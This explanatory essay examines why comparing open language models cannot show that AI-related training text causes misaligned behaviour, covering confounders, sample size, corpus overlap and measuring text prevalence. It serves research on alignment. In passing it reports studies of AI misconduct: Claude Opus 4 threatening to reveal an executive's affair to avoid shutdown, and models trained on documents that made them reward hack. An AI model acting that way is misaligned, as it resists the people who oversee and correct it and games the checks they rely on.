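# Why comparing open language models cannot show that AI-related training text causes their behaviour

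## The causal question and the terms needed to judge it

A few developers release language models together with their training text. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, come with a corpus called the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the Dolma corpora alongside its OLMo models, and a Swiss project documents the data behind its Apertus models. Anyone can search these collections for AI-related text and then test how the models behave. AI-related text here means documents that describe real or fictional AI systems, such as news, novels, safety research and chatbot transcripts.

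Suppose model A's training corpus has more text about dangerous AI than model B's, and model A deceives its developers or tries to avoid shutdown in more of the test scenarios. This does not show that the text caused the difference in behaviour, because A and B also differ in size, in age, in how their developers cleaned the data and in what training came afterwards. Any of these could produce the same difference. Researchers do compare models across corpora in this way. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), for instance, compares Pythia with OLMo 2 because Pythia's corpus, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's corpus, Dolma, contains them.

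Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text. The developer draws this text from a collection of documents called a corpus. Midtraining continues the same task for a shorter stretch on selected, higher-quality data. The result is a base model, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as a supercharged autocomplete with no default personality. A base model continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a villain's speech.

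Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimisation (learning which of two answers a judge prefers) and reinforcement learning (doing more of whatever earned a reward). Developers vary the order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) went through the three stages in that order, while Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and a further alignment stage at the end. A model's training recipe is the full set of choices made in training it, from architecture and data down to the random seeds.

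### The hypothesis behind the comparison

People look for a link between AI-related text and behaviour because of the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout (2025), proposed that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He called for research in three steps: build a dataset and use it to measure existing models, compare remedies at small scale, then have an industry lab try them at large scale. In the comments, he said that fine-tuning experiments had already given similar evidence, but he wanted to know whether the effect would stay strong when the same sort of text was scattered at random through a pretraining mixture. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be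 a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

AI-related training text is usually thought to affect a model's behaviour through the characters the model learns. To predict novels, interviews and forum arguments well, a model has to simulate the characters in them, including robots. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* holds that post-training then refines one such character, the Assistant, roughly within the range of characters learned in pretraining. If the AIs in that range mostly resemble HAL 9000 or the Terminator, the Assistant might take on some of their traits. Anthropic is confident that this account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will still hold with longer and more intensive post-training.

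AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that critics had accused of feeding the problem by publishing a scenario about a misaligned AI, argues that the effect is minor. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rests mainly on the claim that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cites Claude 4, then a current model, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Claude 4 also seemed to share the company's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet and most fictional robots do not. The group also expected reinforcement learning on hard problems to grow from 1–10% of training compute to about half by 2026, though it conceded that nobody has shown that a share of compute equals a share of a model's values.

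Hu and colleagues at Anthropic also provided experimental evidence that text about AI can affect a model's behaviour. They trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing Claude as a habitual reward hacker (a model that games its score instead of doing the task) and another on documents saying it never does this. The first version hacked more. But the researchers concentrated the documents in fine-tuning, which makes them far more salient than the same text scattered through a corpus. Ordinary post-training aimed at behaviour then cut the hacking sharply. A slight increase remained under one condition, and the paper does not explain why.

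The AI Futures Project called any single story a drop in the ocean, and noted that if the effect proves real, developers can filter the data or add stories about good AIs. The first point is sound as advice on whether to publish a story, but it doesn't address the combined effect of all such stories, which a comparison of corpora tries to measure.

The argument from post-training is better, but it depends on post-training having covered the situation at hand. A commenter under the essay objected that a model far outside its post-training might fall back on the characters from pretraining, and there is now evidence of something similar. In safety tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the fact that nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training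 at the time was chat without tool use. In a scenario where the model controlled an email system, it reverted to what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. The misalignment rate, the share of scenarios in which the model took the unwanted action, was higher when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller class of model, the gains from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

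Anthropic went further in a post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*. The company said it believed the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments did not test this, because they added positive stories without removing the negative ones. Two other explanations that fit the same results appear in the discussion of *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay on the statement. The model may have drawn on the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and played the disgruntled employee in a scenario full of planted clues. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive towards power. In either case, a large number of positive stories could have overridden the tendency.

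A defender of Anthropic replied there that the results do show that pretraining still shapes behaviour after post-training, which makes the company's explanation plausible. That seems right, but the evidence doesn't establish more than plausibility, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports direct evidence that AI-related training text can affect behaviour, from 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in that text. Whether such text explains why two particular released models behave differently is a separate question, and it needs a more exact statement than "the text caused the difference".

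### What "caused" means here

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give one. Take a training recipe ψ, a treatment a (some change to that recipe) and an outcome y, such as the misalignment rate. The causal effect is the expected outcome under the changed recipe minus the expected outcome under the unchanged one:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

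The symbol ∅ means "no change", and E is an average over the remaining randomness in training. Everything in ψ except the treatment stays fixed. The effect also depends on the recipe. The same extra text might have a large effect on a small model without post-training and no measurable effect on a large model with a lot of post-training.

Now apply this to A and B. Let ψ be B's recipe, and let the treatment raise B's AI-related text to match A's in kind and amount. Suppose A has a misalignment rate of 30% and B of 18%, a gap of 12 points. The gap splits into two parts:

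(A − B) = (B with A's text − B) + (A − B with A's text)

The first bracket on the right is the causal effect of the text. The second is the effect of every other difference between the two models. If B with A's text would score 20%, the text accounts for 2 points and the other differences for 10. If it would score 35%, the text adds 17 points and the other differences offset 5 of them. If it would score 15%, the text makes B better behaved, and the naive reading gets the sign of the effect wrong. All three cases are consistent with the same scores of 30% and 18%, and we can't tell which is true without the score of B with A's text, a model that nobody has trained.

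The definition also requires researchers to specify which text the AI-related text replaces, a decision they can skip when they simply count documents. With a fixed training budget, adding some text means removing other text. Replacing a billion tokens of other fiction with robot fiction and replacing a billion tokens of computer code with it are different treatments, and they may have quite different effects. "The effect of AI-related text" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies what was replaced.

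### Confounders, mediators and exchangeability

The possible causes can be drawn as a diagram in which one box, for the developer and release date, has arrows to five others: model size, filtering, data mixture, post-training, and the amount of AI-related text. Each of those five has an arrow to behaviour. Filtering and data mixture also have arrows to the amount of AI-related text, since a developer who discards forum posts or adds more code also changes how much discussion of AI remains.

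A researcher wants to know how strongly AI-related text affects behaviour. The two would correlate even if the text had no effect, because the developer and the date are confounders, meaning that they influence both how much AI-related text a model is trained on and how it behaves. A developer who collected web pages in 2020 found few chatbot transcripts, because few existed, and may have released a modest base model with no post-training. One who collected pages in 2025 found many transcripts, and probably trained for longer and added several stages of post-training. Filtering and the data mixture also directly affect both the amount of AI-related text and behaviour, so they are confounders too.

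König and colleagues use calendar time as their main example. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Architectures improved over this period, but developers also increasingly tuned their training data towards the benchmark tasks, so the correlation alone cannot separate the two effects.

A mediator is a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. If AI-related text changes how a base model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and those predictions then change the finished model's behaviour, the predictions are a mediator. Researchers should hold confounders fixed but not mediators, because comparing only models with the same predictions about AI assistants would remove part of the effect being studied.

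Post-training may play both roles. Developers post-train differently for reasons unrelated to their corpora, which makes post-training a rival explanation. But a developer might also see a base model behaving badly because of its text and post-train it more heavily in response, in which case part of the text's effect passes through post-training. Anthropic did something similar between model generations when it reworked its safety training after Claude 4's failures.

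The gap between two groups of models counts as a causal effect only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the outcome a model would have under any given treatment is independent of the treatment it actually got. Suppose one group was trained on much AI-related text and the other on little. If the groups are exchangeable and their developers had swapped the amounts before training, the groups' average behaviour would have swapped too. Random assignment ensures exchangeability on average, but nothing ensures it for released models. König and colleagues stress that observational data alone cannot test the assumption. Only an experiment, or prior knowledge of how the data came about, can support it.

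Exchangeability can also fail because of which models developers publish. Suppose they publish only models that pass some behavioural check, and that training on text about dangerous AI makes behaviour worse. A model trained on a lot of this text then reaches the public mainly when strong post-training made up for the harm. Among published models, large amounts of such text and strong post-training are therefore correlated, even if no developer planned it, and the text looks safer than it is. This is selection bias, and adding more published models to the sample does not remove it.

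### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow a classification from the social sciences to sort the ways in which a study of models can go wrong. Applied to a comparison of released models, it looks like this:

| Validity | What it asks | Where the comparison stands |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given a finite sample? | At risk: few models have fully documented recipes |
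| Internal | Does the estimate reflect a genuine causal effect? | The main threat: confounding and selection bias |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | At risk when the sample pools different model families |
| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome measured match the question? | At risk once stand-ins replace the real quantities |

More data cannot ensure internal validity. Comparing a thousand released models instead of a handful would measure the correlation between text and behaviour very precisely, but that correlation could still be a wrong estimate of the text's effect on behaviour.

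Pooling model families improves statistical validity by enlarging the sample, but it can weaken external validity. The effect may differ from family to family, so the average over Pythia, OLMo and Apertus might describe none of the three. König and colleagues cite earlier work in which conclusions about which training data to select reversed when researchers changed other settings.

They treat construct validity as safe in observational studies unless the study relies on proxies, as studies of AI-related text often do. *Who Put the I in AI?* acknowledges that the version of Dolma it searched is only a proxy for the mixture OLMo 2 trained on, so its figures for that model are approximate. A keyword count is also a proxy for exposure, the amount of AI-related text the model trained on.

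A researcher who attempts the comparison anyway first chooses models, then measures how much AI-related text each was trained on and how each behaves. The researcher then considers other possible explanations for differences in behaviour: model size and length of training; the filtering, mixture and collection date of the training data; and post-training. Statistical adjustment tries to remove the influence of these factors after the fact. Other designs look for accidental variation within a single training run, but interference is a problem there because training on one document changes the parameters that process all the others. In controlled pretraining runs, researchers change the AI-related text themselves and keep the rest of the recipe fixed.

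## Choosing the models: how few can be compared

Researchers can compare only models whose weights and training text they can obtain. Fully open models qualify because their developers release the weights and either the training data or enough detail to reconstruct it. Open-weight models don't qualify because, although anyone can download them and test their behaviour, nobody outside the company can count the AI-related text in the training corpus. Most of the strongest downloadable models are open-weight only. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan et al., 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 among recent releases, and notes that most such releases leave the pretraining corpus undisclosed or only partly documented.

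### Which models qualify in late 2026

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 disclosure requirements. Their search closed on 29 August 2026. They classed 27 releases as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. All 14 met the requirement for replicable training data, and none of the 27 did. The 14 come from only ten families: Pythia, OLMo, Apertus, BLOOM, Amber, K2, Marin, MAP-Neo, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT.

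That is a selected sample, which leaves out Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and closed too early to include Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon. Fewer models meet a stricter standard. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

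The families most useful for the comparison are these (B stands for billion parameters):

| Family | Size | Pretraining tokens | Main text sources | Post-training data released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | up to 12B | 0.3 trillion | The Pile | No post-training |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | about 11 trillion | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM | Yes |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.5–6 trillion | Dolma 3 | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion, then about 4 (8B) or 2 (70B) trillion more | DCLM-Edu, FineWeb2-HQ+ | Yes |
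| Marin | 8B; Snowball 67B | 12.7 trillion; 10 trillion | Nemotron-CC, Dolma, DCLM (8B) | Yes, for Snowball |
| Instella-MoE | 16B | 7.1 trillion | Nemotron-CC-v2, TxT360 | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B to 375B | 5–22 trillion | TxT360-v2, synthetic text | Code to regenerate it |
| Falcon2 | 11B | over 5 trillion | RefinedWeb | No |

OLMo 3 comes close to the ideal because the Allen Institute for AI published its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, as Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes. The largest addition is the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers released 21.6 terabytes of training data. Roughly 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, or written by other models.

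Marin, an open project that documents its training runs in public, is also growing quickly. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced the Snowball model on 29 October, with post-training code and data. A much bigger Marin model, with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, may join the list soon. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pretraining.

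Falcon is a borderline case. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used RefinedWeb, a public web corpus, to represent the training text of Falcon2-11B. But they also list Reddit, Hacker News, arXiv papers and books among its training sources, and Islam and Zaman class every Falcon release as open-weight. A researcher who includes Falcon is therefore measuring only part of its training text. The missing part could matter, because forum discussions are an obvious place to look for talk about AI.

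Only three of the 14 open releases met the audit's requirement to state which domains their text came from, so researchers usually have to work out the composition of the released data themselves. They also can't assume that a new release documents the same things as the previous one. OLMo 3 had the same total score as OLMo 2 in the audit, but it gained credit on three requirements and lost it on three others.

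How many models remain depends on what the researcher wants to compare. Eight base models of about 7 billion parameters remain, counting one per corpus: Pythia 6.9B, BLOOM 7.1B, Amber 7B, MAP-Neo 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Marin 8B, Apertus 8B and K2-Horizon 7B. Six finished assistants have post-training data that outsiders can inspect or regenerate: SmolLM3, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5, Marin Snowball, Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon. Five is a fairer count, because much of Instella-MoE's post-training data came from OLMo 3.

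### Shared sources

Most recent corpora draw on the same filtered web collections. Two of the largest are DCLM and FineWeb, both built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ceron and colleagues tabulated which datasets went into which models. OLMo, SmolLM3 and Apertus were trained on text from both DCLM and FineWeb, Marin 8B on text from DCLM, and EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, on text from FineWeb. By their count, OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin 8B and two large ones with Apertus. They wanted mostly English corpora that did not overlap, and ended up with three model families: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia.

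The shared part can be a large fraction of a model's training data. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that DCLM-Edu, an educational selection from DCLM, made up 47.5% of the text-only data in the first two stages of the model's additional pretraining. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DCLM-Edu came to about a trillion tokens. FineWeb2-HQ+, a multilingual selection from the FineWeb project, made up another 20.1% of the text-only data in those stages.

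Instella-MoE shares training data with other projects at almost every stage. Liu and colleagues pretrained it on TxT360, an earlier version of K2-Horizon's web corpus, then used OLMo 3's midtraining mix and, after that, its data for long documents. OLMo 3's datasets also supplied a large part of the data for supervised fine-tuning, as well as the data for preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Among older models, Pythia, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT all trained on the Pile. The ten families in the audit therefore have at most eight separate corpora.

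This matters because the usual statistical tests treat each model as an independent observation. Suppose DCLM's filter happened to favour patient, explanatory writing, and such writing made models better behaved. OLMo, Marin, SmolLM3 and Apertus would all score better for the same reason. Counting them as four separate pieces of evidence would overstate the certainty of any conclusion about AI-related text.

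### What a handful of models can show

If we set these problems aside and treat every model as independent, the simplest analysis is to compute the correlation r between each model's amount of AI-related text and its misalignment rate. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Researchers call a correlation significant at 5% if unrelated quantities would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, in no more than one sample in 20.

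For n models, the smallest correlation that passes is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the cutoff from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the observations left over after the analysis has used some to fit its line. With ten models, two go on the line's height and slope, eight remain, t is 2.306 and r is 0.63.

| Models | Correlation needed | A sample of this size |
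|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | The non-overlapping families that Ceron and colleagues used |
| 5 | 0.88 | Assistants with inspectable post-training data, counting Instella-MoE with OLMo 3 |
| 8 | 0.71 | Base models near 7 billion parameters, one per corpus |
| 10 | 0.63 | The open families in Islam and Zaman's audit |
| 29 | 0.37 | None available |

These thresholds are hard to meet. A correlation of 0.5 would be substantial for a single ingredient of a training recipe, but if that is the true correlation, ten models give only about a 30% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the usual target for statistical power, a study needs about 29 models. If the true correlation is 0.3, it needs about 85.

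A null result from ten models is therefore weak evidence that the text has no effect. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, which includes both a weak negative correlation and a very strong positive one.

With ten models, a positive correlation must be at least 0.63 to count as significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result therefore overstates it by at least a quarter. If several groups run the comparison with slightly different models and only those with significant positive results publish, every published correlation will be exaggerated.

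A comparison can include more models if it accepts less detailed documentation of their training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) assembled 92 models by relying on broad categories such as web text, code and books, but those categories don't show how much of the text discusses AI.

Controlling for rival explanations makes the shortage much worse. There are at least six: model size, number of training tokens, date of the data, filtering, mixture and post-training. Suppose a researcher can express each as a single number and enters all six into a regression with ten models. The controls use up six more degrees of freedom, leaving two. The researcher is now testing the partial correlation, which is the correlation between text and behaviour after removing whatever the controls can predict of each. It has to reach 0.95 to be significant.

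Even if AI-related text had a strong effect, a partial correlation that high would be unlikely, because errors in measuring the text and the behaviour would weaken the correlation. With eight controls, no degrees of freedom remain, so the regression generally fits the ten models perfectly, even if every number in it is random, and no test is possible. Six numbers are already a generous simplification, since post-training alone involves several stages, each with its own data. Leaving out the controls saves degrees of freedom but brings back the confounding.

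### Many models from one family

Using every model in a family adds little to the comparison. The models share a corpus, a developer and most of a training recipe, so they are likely to behave alike for reasons that have nothing to do with AI-related text. This applies to Pythia, which comes in a range of sizes, and to the four K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus.

Survey statisticians handle this kind of clustering with a design effect, the factor by which it shrinks the useful sample:

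design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of models per family, and ρ is the correlation between two siblings in the part of their behaviour that AI-related text does not explain. The formula applies when all siblings were trained on the same amount of AI-related text, as they are when they share one corpus in the same proportions.

If twelve models come from four families of three and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the twelve carry as much information as 12 / 2.6, or about 4.6, independent models. A researcher who treated all twelve as independent would accept a correlation of 0.58 as significant, when the right threshold is around 0.9. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the loss is still severe at lower values. With ρ at 0.5, the twelve models carry as much information as six independent ones.

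Adding more models from the same family hardly helps. As m grows, the number of independent models that one family counts as approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8. Four families then count as at most five independent models, even if each contains a hundred. A researcher would need at least 24 families to reach the 29 independent models required for a true correlation of 0.5. This calculation also assumes that the families are independent of each other, which is doubtful because they share web collections.

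Large families are useful for other questions. K2-Horizon includes two pairs of models that trained on identical batches of data, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size or architecture. They can't be used to study the effect of AI-related text, because both models in a pair trained on exactly the same text.

### Corpora that resemble each other

To learn how AI-related text affects models, researchers need models trained on quite different amounts of it, but the training corpora may not differ enough. Ceron and colleagues, for example, found that the average political stances of four pretraining datasets correlated at 0.96. AI-related text may not be as uniform across datasets, but much of it comes from the same web pages as the political content.

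The way developers choose data also makes their corpora more alike. The K2-Horizon team chose its mixture by predicted benchmark scores and ended up with a web-heavy one. Xu and colleagues added a source to Apertus 1.5 only if it improved results in a small trial run. Teams that use similar benchmarks to select from the same public collections will tend to keep similar text.

A made-up example shows how much this costs. Suppose that each extra percentage point of AI-related text in a corpus raises the misalignment rate by 10 points, and that everything else about the models scatters the rate with a standard deviation of 5 points. Let s be the standard deviation, across corpora, of the share of AI-related text. The expected correlation is

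r = 10s / √((10s)² + 5²)

If s is half a percentage point, the correlation is 0.71 and the study needs about 13 models for 80% power. If s is a tenth of a percentage point, the correlation falls to 0.20 and the study needs about 200 models, even though the causal effect of the text is the same.

Including one model trained on an unusual corpus can produce a high correlation that depends on that model alone. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which predates the boom in chatbots, so its training data may have had far less AI-related text than that of newer models. Including it widens the spread. But if the other seven models in a sample of eight were trained on nearly equal amounts, the correlation is in effect a comparison of Pythia with the rest, and Pythia differs from them in many other ways. Researchers can check for this by dropping each model in turn and seeing whether the correlation remains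 high.

### What developers choose to release

The available models are also not a random sample of the models that developers trained, partly because some releases need permission. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports training 16 Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and 48 models with a different, linear architecture. It reports that only the Transformer weights were cleared for release. The recipes and benchmark results for the other 48 are public, but testing how those models behave requires training them again. This kind of selection shrinks the sample, but it biases the comparison only if the architecture also affects behaviour.

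Developers usually discard failed runs too. The first run of the opening stage of Apertus 1.5 8B used too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). It also accidentally left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code subsets, because the data was scattered across personal directories and there was no single list of it. The model's text ability got worse, so the team reasonably discarded the run and started again. The discarded model would have been worth comparing with its successor, because it had the same architecture and starting point but trained on much less English web text. However, the different learning rate would have made it harder to attribute any difference in behaviour to the data. The episode also shows that a model's training data can differ from the list of intended datasets.

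Selection does the most damage in the case described earlier, where developers release only models that pass a behavioural check. *K2-Horizon* describes a safety check on the finished models, as well as evaluation findings that feed back into later data and training stages. To see how large the bias can be, suppose that a developer trains equal numbers of four types of model, with these misalignment rates:

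| | Weak post-training | Strong post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Little AI-related text** | 20% | 10% |
| **Much AI-related text** | 30% | 20% |

In this example, the text always adds 10 points. If the developer releases only models with a rate of 20% or lower, the models with a lot of AI-related text and weak post-training stay private. Among the released models, those with little AI-related text average 15% and those with a lot average 20%, so the text appears to add only 5 points. Comparing only models with strong post-training would recover the 10 points, but that requires a good measure of how strong each model's post-training was.

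Public records made before the results are known reduce this problem. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes how Marin documents the architecture, data and predicted loss of its 535-billion-parameter run on GitHub during training. Outsiders would therefore at least know about the run if it failed. Researchers can similarly publish a fixed list of models before they measure any behaviour. Otherwise, with such a small sample, whether they include Falcon or how many sizes of Pythia they count could decide whether the result is statistically significant.

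## Measuring how much AI-related text each model read and how each behaves

After choosing the models, a researcher must estimate how much AI-related text each one read and how often it behaves in misaligned ways. Systematic errors in these estimates are worse than random ones. For example, a keyword list that produces more false matches in newer corpora can create a correlation where none exists.

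### Deciding what counts

Researchers define AI-related text very differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) searched newspapers and tweets for terms that included "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle". *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searched education forums for "AI" and for product names, including the writing aid Grammarly. The first list would pick up an article about customer databases, and the second would miss most 1950s novels about robots.

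Some of the most prominent prevalence figures measure text written by AI, not text about AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July. Both figures include recipes written by chatbots but exclude stories about murderous robots written by people. Only chatbot transcripts clearly count as both text by AI and text about AI.

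Both studies used the same detector, Open Pangram, so the gap between these two figures also shows how much a definition can matter. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors and weighted their sample to represent pages in all languages, while Pew reported the share of English pages that the detector flagged. The difference in languages is unlikely to explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI-generated text on English pages than on others.

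### Phrase counts and keyword lists

The simplest way to measure text about AI is to count how often a phrase appears. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that does this across Dolma, the Pile and two other corpora, which total 5 trillion tokens. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in the list, so the engine only has to find the first and last to count them. A count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

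*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool that can count the documents containing a phrase as well as the phrase's total occurrences. These counts can differ a lot, because one novel may use the word "robot" 500 times.

A phrase count includes only exact matches. *Counting Clues* (2025) explains that Infini-gram matches tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space changes the result. A query can join at most four alternatives with "or", and it can find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. Phrase counts therefore work much better for fixed phrases, such as the standard sentences chatbots use to describe themselves, than for a broad subject.

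The counts also need a common scale. According to *Who Put the I in AI?*, phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, a tenfold difference. But the Dolma index is nearly seven times as large, so the rates per billion tokens are 0.54 and 0.36, a ratio of only 1.5. These rates also depend on how a program splits text into tokens. The Pile has 383 billion tokens by that paper's count and 286 billion by Elazar and colleagues' count, so the same number of occurrences gives a rate a third higher with the second count.

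Keyword lists flag more text. The list in *Alignment Pretraining* has nearly 700 terms. Some flag a document on their own ("HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "transformer"), while others work only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, the broadest published figure for text about AI. However, the researchers designed it to flag less than 10% while catching all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of conflict between humans and intelligent non-human entities. They accepted false matches to achieve this, and general technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. The figure is a reasonable guide to how much data such a filter removes, but a poor estimate of how much of the web is about AI.

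This kind of list also flags long documents more easily than short ones, because "robot" and "dangerous" can appear hundreds of pages apart in a book and still count as a match. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. A corpus with many books would therefore appear to contain more AI-related text than a corpus of forum posts, even if both discussed AI equally often.

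Recall is the share of AI-related documents that a method finds, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are AI-related. Both vary with the source. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Reddit communities devoted to arguing about AI. In a preliminary check, a keyword search kept fewer than a third of the posts they had sampled by hand, presumably because people there rarely need to name the subject. Yüce and colleagues had a problem with precision instead. A language model classified only about 6.5% of their keyword matches as irrelevant overall, but more than half in one topic, because "LLM" in a law school forum also means Master of Laws.

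The share of documents that a method flags depends on both quantities:

flagged share = true share × recall / precision

Suppose that AI-related documents make up 2% of a forum corpus and 2% of an academic corpus. With 50% recall and 90% precision on the forum corpus, the list flags 1.1% of documents. With 90% recall and 40% precision on the academic corpus, it flags 4.5%, so the academic corpus appears to have four times as many AI-related documents. The errors can also hide a real difference. With the same recall and precision, the list would flag about 2.2% of documents in both a forum corpus with a true share of 4% and an academic corpus with a true share of 1%.

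### Classifiers, random samples and tone

A better approach is to draw a random sample of documents from each corpus, have a language model classify them, and have people check some of the labels. If 1% of documents are AI-related, a sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. Rarer categories need larger samples. If only 0.05% of documents describe an AI deceiving people, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five of them, and estimating their share to within a fifth of its true value takes nearly 200,000 documents.

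Classifiers make mistakes too, but researchers can correct for these if they know the error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that the classifier flags. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a Claude Haiku model labelled 22.3% of 1.25 million online comments toxic. Measured against human labels, its recall was 65.1% and its false-positive rate was 18.8%. With these rates, the formula gives a true share of about 7.6%, and the raw figure is nearly three times that.

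False positives distort the estimate most when the true share is small. If 0.3% of a corpus is AI-related and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of everything else, most of the flagged documents are mistakes. This matters most for an older corpus such as the Pile. Pew Research Center found a similar problem when it compared two detectors of AI-written text. Both showed the same trend, but some of the largest differences between their results were for pages from before ChatGPT.

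Visokay and colleagues estimated these errors using web pages from before 2022. Hardly any of those pages contain AI-generated text, so nearly everything a detector flags in them is a false positive. They let the false-positive rate vary by language, type of website and length of text. A researcher could test a classifier for chatbot transcripts on old pages in the same way. This method doesn't work for AI-related text in general, because people have written about robots for a century, so each corpus needs its own hand-labelled sample.

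People also disagree about what is relevant. When two annotators checked 583 posts for Yüce and colleagues, one marked 10% as irrelevant and the other 26%. Researchers should write rules for borderline cases, such as a job advert that mentions machine learning once, before any labelling starts.

Because of such passing mentions, it matters whether we count documents or tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so the medical share of documents could be 18% or about 77%, depending on whether one mention is enough to count a document as medical. Models train on tokens, so a token count is closer to what a model learned from.

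A definition of tone needs to separate an author's attitude to AI from the behaviour of the AI in the text. An angry post about AI-generated art is hostile to AI but doesn't depict an AI with bad goals, whereas a calm research paper about a model that deceives its developers does. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is about how text depicts AI, so an ordinary sentiment score measures the wrong thing. Such a score may not even measure hostility to AI, since 67.2% of toxic posts in the pro-AI communities that Zhang and colleagues studied attacked people who oppose AI.

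Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by labelling the target of each toxic post and counting criticism as toxic only if it was rude. For AI-related text, a useful label would record whether the AI in the document behaves well, badly or neither. Researchers should report the share of each type, because the average score would be the same for a corpus of neutral product reviews and one split evenly between stories about murderous computers and stories about loyal robots.

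### From prevalence to exposure

Prevalence is the share of a corpus that is AI-related, while exposure is the amount of AI-related text a model processes during its training run. The two can rank models differently. Suppose that 0.1% of one model's 4 trillion training tokens are AI-related, and 0.3% of another's 300 billion. The first model has a third of the prevalence but trained on 4 billion AI-related tokens, against 0.9 billion for the second. If the first model behaves worse, then bad behaviour correlates positively with exposure and negatively with prevalence.

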